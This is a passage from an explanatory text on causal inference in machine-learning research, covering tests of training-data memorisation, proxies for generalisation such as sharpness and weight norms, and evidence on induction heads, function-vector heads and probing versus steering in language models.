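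One substitute researchers have tried is to compare the text with others published after the developer finished collecting data. But newer texts mention new events and differ in topic and style, so a model may predict the older text better even if it never trained on it. Texts from just before and just after the collection date are more alike, and one study compared scientific papers from the months on either side of February 2023, the cutoff for the model OpenLLaMA. This resembles regression discontinuity with the date in place of rank, but the actual cutoff may differ from the assumed one. If the developer had copied the archive a year earlier, neither group would be in the training data, and the comparison would show no difference even if the model had trained on thousands of older papers.

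Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can mislead, even if the published version was chosen at random, because publication can influence other texts in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about them.

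Random, meaningless text avoids this problem. Before publishing an article, the author picks a string, perhaps a nine-digit number, at random from a set and hides it in the web page's code. Later the author ranks all the strings in the set by the probability the model gives them. If the model did not train on the chosen string and nothing else in its data depends on the choice, the string is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it lands among the first k of n strings is at most k/n. With 1,000 strings, it would rank in the top ten by chance 1% of the time.

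This holds however the model behaves, because at most k strings can occupy the top k places in any model. The strings that the author didn't choose supply the missing comparison. But the author must insert the string before the developer collects the data, so the method can't help with texts already in circulation. It also has no power if the developer strips out hidden text.

For older texts, Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim reproduction as evidence that a model trained on the passage. This assumes that a model without that training would almost certainly not produce it. Lesci and colleagues point out the same assumption in earlier work on memorisation, and consider it reasonable for long and complex passages but not for short or simple ones.

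Estimating an average effect over many texts is easier than proving a claim about one. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the effect of including a text in the training data and compares three ways of measuring it. One is a randomised trial that trains many models, with a coin flip for each model to decide whether one text goes in. Another trains a single model, with a coin flip for each of many texts. This is also a randomised trial, but it has interference, meaning that the treatment of one case affects the outcome of another. Each included text changes the weights and so affects the scores of all the others. To deal with this, Even and colleagues assume that no single text changes the model very much.

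The third way is to compare texts known to be in a finished model's training data with texts known not to be. This is an observational study, and other differences between the two groups are confounders. Even and colleagues correct for these differences statistically. The correction requires that every kind of text had some chance of being in either group. An article about an election held after the training cutoff had no chance of being in the training data, so this requirement fails for the easiest comparisons.

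Sometimes a developer has already split documents at random for other reasons. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses such a split to study Wikipedia documents that a developer had given up to three times the usual weight in training. Because the developer held out documents at random, the difference in memorisation between trained and held-out documents is a fair estimate of the combined effect of including a document and giving it extra weight. This comparison alone can't separate the two effects, because the model wasn't trained on the held-out documents at all.

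### Applying the designs to internal features

These studies all measure the probabilities that a model gives to text. Nobody appears to have published a natural experiment in training whose outcome is an internal feature. The closest work tracks a network's internals across checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the importance of features at different stages of training, but much else in the network also changes between those stages. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) intervenes on the activations at each stage.

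Difference-in-differences can use outcomes other than probabilities, such as a feature's activation. To test whether a feature responds to familiar text, a researcher could record its activation on two batches of text, before and after the model trains on only one of them, and compare the changes. The feature's direction may shift between checkpoints, so the researcher would have to locate it again each time, preferably with texts from neither batch. Regression discontinuity could also use an internal measurement, by testing whether a probe can detect strings just inside the vocabulary at an earlier layer than strings just outside it.

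These designs are poorly suited to many of the features that matter most for safety, because they compare texts or subwords within a single model. If training on a batch of documents makes the model more inclined to refuse requests in general, its responses to trained and held-out texts change together, and subtracting one change from the other removes the effect. Measuring an effect on the whole model requires other models for comparison.

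Even a successful study of this kind would show only how training affects a feature, not how the feature affects behaviour. To estimate the effect of a suspected cause, economists sometimes use an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose that training on a text raises a feature's activation by 0.2 and the text's log-probability by 0.1 nats. If training affected the log-probability only through the feature, each unit of activation would add 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 nats. But a training step adjusts nearly all of a network's weights at once, so it almost certainly affects the log-probability in other ways too, and the estimate of 0.5 would include those effects.

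## Comparing many trained networks

Researchers have most often compared many trained networks to learn what makes them generalise, or perform well on new data. A large network can memorise its training examples even when their labels are arbitrary, yet networks often generalise well. The outcome in these studies is the generalisation gap, the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

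### Proxies for a simple solution

A natural explanation is that some networks learn a simple rule while others memorise. Nobody can measure this difference directly in a large network, so researchers calculate proxies from the weights. One is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Another is sharpness, how steeply the training error rises when the weights change slightly. The intuition is that memorising many separate details takes large or finely tuned weights.

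Sharpness also depends on the learning rate, η. Near a minimum of the error, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01 and 20 when η = 0.1, so training with a higher learning rate can settle only where the curvature is lower. A higher learning rate may also improve generalisation in a way that doesn't involve sharpness, which would make it a confounder.

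Here is an invented example with four networks at each of three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Sharpness of the four networks | Their generalisation gaps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12, 14, 11, 13 |
| 0.03 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 16, 18, 15, 17 |
| 0.01 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 20, 22, 19, 21 |

The twelve networks form 66 pairs. The sharper network has the larger gap in 57 pairs and the smaller gap in 9. Kendall's rank correlation τ is the difference between these counts divided by the total number of pairs, (57 − 9)/66 = 0.73. But at each learning rate, the sharper network has the larger gap in three pairs and the smaller gap in the other three, so τ is 0. If sharpness affected the gap, we would expect sharper networks to have larger gaps even when the learning rate is the same.

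### Varying one setting at a time

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to separate such cases on a large scale. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Repeating the experiment and adding a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have helped to predict the gap.

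They calculated τ for more than 40 measures, first over all the networks and then within groups of three that differed in only one hyperparameter. The second score, Ψ, averages τ over all the groups for each hyperparameter and then over the seven hyperparameters. A measure that captured only a network's depth would have τ = 0.362 but Ψ = 0.11, because it would be useless for the other six hyperparameters.

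However, Ψ doesn't remove confounding. When two networks differ only in learning rate, the learning rate can still change both the measure and the gap. A high Ψ is better evidence than a high τ because the same coincidence would have to occur for several different hyperparameters.

To address confounding more directly, Jiang and colleagues used conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher value of the measure μ, and V_g which has the larger gap. With a set S of hyperparameters held constant, the score is

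K(μ) = min over |S| ≤ 2 of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

where H is the uncertainty about V_g and I is how much of it disappears once we know V_μ. The minimum is over all sets of up to two hyperparameters, so a measure scores well only if no such set explains away its relation to the gap. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.43 with nothing held constant and 0 with the learning rate held constant, so K is 0. The results for CIFAR-10 included these:

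| Measure | τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Spectral measure | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output, and the spectral measure is based on how much each layer can stretch its input. The spectral measure ranks networks in the wrong direction, but its K is still fairly high because mutual information doesn't depend on the direction of a relationship.

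Sharpness had the highest positive rank correlations. Its information score fell by about two thirds when hyperparameters were held constant, from 0.174 to 0.054, but this may not be due to confounding. The score for the noisy copy of the true gap (last row of the table) fell in almost the same proportion, from 0.152 to 0.050, although its relation to the gap is certainly not spurious. Holding hyperparameters constant also removes real differences in generalisation, so a fall of this size doesn't count against sharpness.

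A positive K doesn't establish causation either. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that holding two hyperparameters constant leaves the others free to act as confounders. Holding all seven constant doesn't help, because no variation is left and the score must be zero. Training several networks with the same settings and different random seeds would restore some variation. But the measure and the gap both depend on the final weights, so some other property of those weights could still be a common cause.

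### What an average can hide

Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averaging, because it can hide cases where a measure fails. The original sharpness measure in the 2019 study, which includes the weight norm, had an average correlation of Ψ = 0.398. But for changes in dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, its correlation was −0.359, so anyone who used it to choose a dropout rate would usually have chosen badly.

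They therefore looked at the worst case. They trained about 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, data set and amount of training data. They took pairs of combinations that differed in one setting and counted how often each of 24 measures ranked the networks wrongly. Every measure had at least one pair for which it was wrong with every random seed. They had already discarded comparisons in which the gaps were too similar to rank reliably, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

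Judging a measure by its worst result over so many comparisons is severe, since one odd combination is enough to fail it. The worst result is more useful for finding where a measure fails. Most measures predicted the effect of adding training data, but the effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. When the comparison was limited to photographs of house numbers, the path norm ranked networks of different depths without error. A researcher could rely on it for that comparison without believing that it explains generalisation everywhere.

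Later studies found more failures of this kind. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that for one type of image classifier, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within subgroups of similarly trained networks, but the correlations over all the subgroups together were only 0.30 and −0.36. Here pooling the networks hides a relationship, which is the reverse of the invented example. The study also found that sharpness tracks the learning rate even where this doesn't help to predict generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that a small change to the learning rate or the optimiser can reverse the path norm's trend as training data increase, while barely changing the network's performance.

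### Changing the measure but not the function

Some measures fail a simpler test because they can change while the network's outputs stay the same. For example, if a network with two weights computes b · max(0, ax), multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 does not change its outputs. If it trains on a single example, x = 1 with correct answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error, any positive a and b with ab = 1 fit perfectly. The largest curvature of the loss is then a² + b², which is also the squared weight norm. This is 2 when a = b = 1, but 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both proxies rise about fiftyfold, while the network generalises exactly as before.

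This intervenes on the proxy without changing the outcome, which rules out ordinary sharpness and the weight norm as causes of generalisation in their own right, though they may still be good predictors. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training picks the smallest weights that separate the data by a required margin, so small weights indicate widely separated classes and a low expected error. Doubling the weights afterwards leaves every classification the same. The norm predicts the error because both depend on the data.

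One remedy is to measure sharpness with changes proportional to each weight, as in the best measure of the 2019 study. In the two-weight network, this gives a curvature of 2 for both versions. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose another. They take the curvatures λ₁, λ₂, … of the loss with respect to one layer's weights, divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and define sharpness as

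−H_α = −(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

where α is a parameter the researcher chooses. The measure is high when a few directions have most of the curvature. With α = 2 and four equal curvatures, for example, it is −log 4, or −1.39. If one direction has 97% of the curvature and the others 1% each, it rises to −0.06. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor, so the shares don't change.

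Zhang and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap. However, they present the result for the value of α that gave the highest correlation, which tends to overstate how well the measure would do on new networks. The measure's invariance to rescaling also doesn't prevent confounding by hyperparameters that affect both the measure and the gap.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combine sharpness with a second measure of the network's complexity. They take pairs in which one network is lower on both measures and count how often that network has the larger gap. In one image classifier, sharpness for tiny weight changes combined with the weight norm was wrong in 49.5% of such pairs, about the same as guessing. Measuring sharpness over larger changes reduced this to 3.4%.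 When they pooled four architectures, the error rate rose to 29.9% with the weight norm but was only 2.1% with a "function norm", which measures the size of the network's outputs. For another classifier, every combination was wrong at least 27.7% of the time.

The function norm may succeed partly because Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Doubling all of a network's outputs raises its function norm and its loss on the images it gets wrong, but leaves its classifications the same. They also created their networks by varying hyperparameters within each setting, so hyperparameters could still confound the result.

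### Related networks are not separate cases

A study of many networks can contain less evidence than its size suggests. Each comparison by Dziugaite and colleagues used 100 pairs of networks, but the pairs came from 20 networks. Each of the ten networks trained with one combination of settings was paired with each of the ten trained with another, so one unusual network would affect ten pairs.

This problem is much worse with released language models. Suppose a researcher compares 40 models, ten from each of four developers, and finds an internal feature in all the models from two developers and in none of the others. The models with the feature also refuse more requests. A test that treats the models as 40 independent cases will give a tiny p-value. But models from one developer often share data and training methods, which could explain both the feature and the refusals. If we instead treat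 each developer as one case, there are only six ways to choose which two have the feature. Even a perfect separation then has a one-sided p-value of 1/6, no matter how many models we add from the same four developers.

When a property varies among one developer's models, a researcher can learn from comparing those models with one another. This comparison holds the developer constant, but not size or release date. Models that other people make by further training a released model belong in the same group as the original for the same reason.

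### Training networks to be flatter or sharper

The best check is to change the proxy measure and see whether generalisation changes. Jiang and colleagues avoided this because researchers can't set such measures to any value they like. Researchers can penalise a measure during training, but this may make training harder in other ways, or have no effect because ordinary training already keeps the measure low.

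Two later studies used grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested two properties that correlate with generalisation, flatness and neural collapse, in which the activations for each class form a tight cluster. Networks generalised just as well when neural collapse was prevented. Using a penalty to push networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, even in image classifiers and language models that normally show no such delay. They conclude that flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, but the delay could also be a side effect of the penalty disrupting training.

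Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, instead pushed networks toward flatter minima with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which reduces the highest loss found near the current weights. The networks were small transformers trained on addition with remainders, such as (a + b) mod 97. SAM alone made them much flatter, but they still only memorised the training data. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, led to generalisation. Combining the two led to generalisation up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the training data, though each pass with SAM takes more computation.

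In one example from Harwani's paper, flatness fails to distinguish a small network that memorises from one that generalises. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network uses one hidden unit for each training example, and the generalising network uses one for each of the four possible combinations of the first two numbers. With d = 10, 100 training examples and the paper's scale parameter set to 1, both networks have a total curvature of 12, but the squared weight norm is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one.

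Harwani presents these results as a challenge to Han and colleagues, but flat networks that memorise show only that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation. Harwani also reports that sharp networks often generalise, which is evidence that flatness is not necessary either. But the two papers favour different measures of flatness, so a network can be sharp by one and flat by the other.

The success of weight decay doesn't show that the norm itself causes generalisation, because weight decay changes the norm by changing what the network learns. Rescaling changes the norm without changing the function, so generalisation stays the same. Harwani suspects that the norm is a proxy for the network's capacity, and cites a study in which a different optimiser produced generalising networks with much larger norms.

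## Structures and abilities that appear together during training

Checkpoints from a single training run can show the order in which a network's properties developed, which comparisons between finished networks can't. The best-known structure studied this way is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns in language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using what came earlier in the prompt. They had worked out the mechanism in tiny models but couldn't do the same in large ones, so they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

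### How two attention heads continue a pattern

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer, called the previous-token head, adds information to the activations at "Dursley" indicating that the preceding token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, an ordinary transformer must have at least two layers to do this.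 The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour rather than by this mechanism. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. Because the tokens were random, knowing which words usually go together didn't help the model predict them. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying).

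They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at two positions in the text. The loss at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the score is

score = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀

where L₅₀₀ and L₅₀ are the average losses at the 500th and 50th tokens over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4, an improvement of 0.4 nats, and the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. The score covers every way in which earlier text can help. Many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the score is the share of new cases the model gets right.

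### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights through training, measuring how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and the difference stayed small throughout their training.

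The models' mistakes also changed. After the window, a model was better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name appears several times. But it was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier and the model predicted it again. Unlike a general improvement in language ability, a copying mechanism would explain this mistake.

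Two such sharp changes are unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Models trained on the same data set received the same examples in the same order, although small models trained only on books went through the same change. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of the model's size. The six large models in the 2022 study had the same context length and started with the same batch size, so their similar timing is weaker evidence than six independent observations would be.

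The timing is also imprecise in the large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per model, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. For four of the six models, only the checkpoint at 4.3 billion tokens falls inside the window, so nobody could tell from these data whether the heads or the ability came first.

Even if a structure and an ability appeared at exactly the same time, a common cause could explain both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may learn at this point to combine the work of different layers. This would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve predictions late in a text. Induction heads would then be a visible sign of the change but cause only part of the improvement.

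### An architecture that shifts both changes

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified "smeared key" models, each key that a head compares with the current token's query is a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now contain information about "Mrs" without a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads produce the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they had without smeared keys.

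This is better evidence than simultaneous appearance, because the researchers chose the architecture and both the heads and the ability changed in response. It also counts against the explanation based on combining layers, at least in the smallest models, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer. But the experiment changed the architecture, which can affect more than the induction heads. Like an instrumental variable, it isolates the effect of induction heads only if smeared keys don't help in any other way, and they might, because they give every head easier access to the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tried the change only in models with one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large improvement, and that other mechanisms may supplement them in bigger models.

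Researchers can isolate the heads more completely in an artificial setting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose training reduces to changes in 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than when all 19 could change. The other 16 therefore did not need to change for the head to emerge in that model, but the model had only one simple task to learn.

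### Four further arguments and how the researchers graded them

The third line of evidence comes from removing heads from trained models one at a time and remeasuring the in-context learning score, which Olsson and colleagues did more than 50,000 times. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For most of the other heads, removal improved the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute, so a better score doesn't always mean a better model.

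Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately. In-context learning can depend on interactions between these layers and the attention heads, which makes the effect of removing one head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for their large models.

Fourth, some heads in the 13-billion-weight model met the strict definition of an induction head and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task. In that task, "April frog" belongs with "March snake" because both combine a month with an animal. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to more than literal copying, but a few chosen heads can't show how much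 they contribute.

The fifth argument is that in small models, researchers can read the mechanism from the weights and work out that it should help. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a test of the mechanism in two-layer models. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with a rule that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens added another 10%. The standard description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but not for the induction head.

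The sixth argument is an extrapolation. All the measurements look similar in small and large models, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same.

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument by model type. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
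| Appearing at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
| Reading the mechanism from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
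| Similarity of small and large models | None | None | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational in large models. For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something, it rates the evidence as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and as medium in large models, where the evidence is partly correlational and partly mechanistic.

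These grades are rightly less certain for large models, which have more heads and so more room for mechanisms that don't fit in small ones. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other kinds of heads that combine layers form in the same window, and matter more than induction heads above some model size. They also warned that the mechanism could change later in training while the score stays at 0.4 nats.

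### Function-vector heads

Later work has found a rival mechanism, function-vector heads, in larger models. These attention heads produce a function vector, which is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They identified induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's worked examples, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

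Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model. Removing the best induction heads can therefore remove heads that produce function vectors too, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of induction.

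To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

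The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only by where they attend. They reduced this problem by testing the heads on different tasks from those used to select them.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached almost the opposite conclusion with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama got 91.3% right. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered its accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, to 59.7%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it by only 5.4 points. Removing the top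 3% lowered it to 51.5%, close to guessing. Removing the top 1% from InternLM2 had a smaller effect, lowering its accuracy from 88.1% to 73.4%.

The researchers did not protect function-vector heads, so some of the damage may have come from removing heads that serve both functions. A second experiment partly addresses this by keeping the heads and blocking only the attention that induction would use, from each token to those that had followed similar tokens. With 1% of heads blocked, Llama scored 65.3%, nearly as low as with the heads removed. However, in this task the block also covered the labels in the examples, which any other mechanism in the same heads might depend on.

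The choice of task probably explains some of the disagreement. "Foo" and "Bar" appear in every prompt, so a head that copies the right label can answer the question. A prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and then asks about Egypt, doesn't contain the word "Cairo". Induction heads could be essential for the first kind of task and unimportant for the second.

### When an early stage looks like a cause

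Yin and Steinhardt also examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up producing function vectors had high induction scores earlier, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possibility they consider is that some heads do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied.

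A precursor of this kind can look like a cause. Few-shot accuracy in these models started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Someone with only the checkpoints might conclude that induction heads perform few-shot tasks in the finished model, even though another mechanism had mostly replaced them by then. Conversely, if removing induction heads from the finished model has no effect, they may still have been necessary earlier in training for the later mechanism to develop.

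A third possibility is that the early stage is common but unnecessary. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some walk without crawling first. Heads may pass through an induction stage simply because copying is easier to learn. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, gives an example of an even less useful early structure. The selectivity of individual neurons, which once seemed a promising way to interpret finished networks, turned out to be a leftover from early training.

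To find out whether a stage is necessary for a later ability, an experimenter has to prevent the stage during training and see whether the ability still develops. Removing heads from a finished model can't show this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to doing this experiment. They trained one model with a billion weights in the usual way and another with a method they call HAPAX. HAPAX ignores the model's errors on any token that it could predict by continuing an earlier matching pair. This excluded errors on 31.7% of the training tokens and removed most of the reward for copying.

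The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the standard model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the standard model, and the sudden change disappeared. As a control, Şahin and colleagues ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The loss of copying therefore came from the choice of ignored tokens rather than their number.

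Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as naming capitals. The HAPAX model got 19.5% right and the standard model 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the correct answer sometimes appears among the examples by chance, which rewards copying. When they excluded such cases, the HAPAX model scored higher, at 22.1% against 15.1%, and the ability appeared at about the same point in training in both models.

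This is strong evidence that few-shot learning of this kind doesn't require many induction heads to form suddenly. It is weaker evidence that induction is unnecessary, because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it, and a little copying may be enough to start the other mechanism. The main comparison used one random seed. Two runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends, but accuracy was low on many of the tasks, so it is unclear what would happen with harder tasks in more capable models.

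### Different measures of in-context learning

The 2022 study measured something else, so none of this plainly refutes it. Yin and Steinhardt checked both measures in the same models. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. The difference between the two kinds of head shrank as models got larger.

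The original data already suggested that the loss score misses much of what people mean by in-context learning. After the sudden change, the score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights, although larger models are generally much better at learning tasks from examples. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover.

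Şahin and colleagues recalculated the loss score using only tokens that copying could not predict. The standard model's sudden improvement disappeared, and its score no longer differed significantly from the HAPAX model's. So the loss score rises suddenly mainly because the model's copying improves suddenly, which helps it predict the many repetitions in ordinary text. Induction heads and the rise in the loss score appear together partly because both reflect the model's ability to copy.

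That also affects how to interpret an experiment that seems to support the original claim. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training examples that contributed most to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. Many contained repetitive material such as LaTeX or XML code. Leaving out up to 10% of the examples, chosen for their high influence, made the heads form later, and duplicating such examples made them form earlier. Leaving out or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect. The in-context learning score rose and fell with the heads, and Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence for the link.

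The experiment shows that these examples affect both the heads and the score. But a model trained on repetitive text may learn several ways to exploit repetition, and induction heads are only one of them, so the training data could still be a common cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. They also measured in-context learning by a difference in loss, so their result is compatible with the finding that few-shot learning can develop without strong copying.

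### When can researchers read a property, and when can they steer with it?

Checkpoints can also show whether a representation becomes decodable before it can be used to change behaviour. In *Lagged Coupling* (September 2026), Xun followed six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights across eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The study used four families of tasks, all with tightly controlled answer formats. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe for the correct answer, measured how well the model's own output distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and steered the model along the probe's direction.

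The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint onwards. The outputs improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC was 0.524 at step 1,000, close to guessing, and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. Steering rarely worked. Xun compared its effect, averaged over the tasks, with that of adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the result was within two standard deviations of the random effect. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

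If the scores followed a normal distribution, about two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so chance could explain the single success. The four early failures are harder to attribute to chance because they were all among the 12 earliest results, where about 0.3 results would be expected to fall that far in the negative direction.

According to Xun's title, representations become readable before they become causal, but Xun did not observe them becoming causal. Steering never began to work reliably, so the time lag could not be measured. The probe worked and steering didn't for at least 142,000 steps. The start of the lag is also uncertain, because the probes were already almost perfect at the first checkpoint. Some of the information may have been decodable before training began, as parts of speech were in the untrained layers of ELMo.

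The result may also reflect the probe's direction more than the representation. Xun steered at the site selected for the probe, and Billa had found that the layer where a probe is most accurate can be a very poor place to steer. Tests at several strengths make it less likely that the edits were too weak, but another direction or several simultaneous edits might still have worked. Measurement noise also grew with model size. In the largest model, it was 0.033 on Xun's scale, about twice the largest effect found in any model, so the study could have missed a small real effect there.

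Xun specified two tests in advance, one for whether the onset of control shifts with model size and one for whether control develops steadily over training. Both were inconclusive. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 pointed in the same direction, but Xun had decided beforehand that results from fewer than three sizes would count only as weak support.

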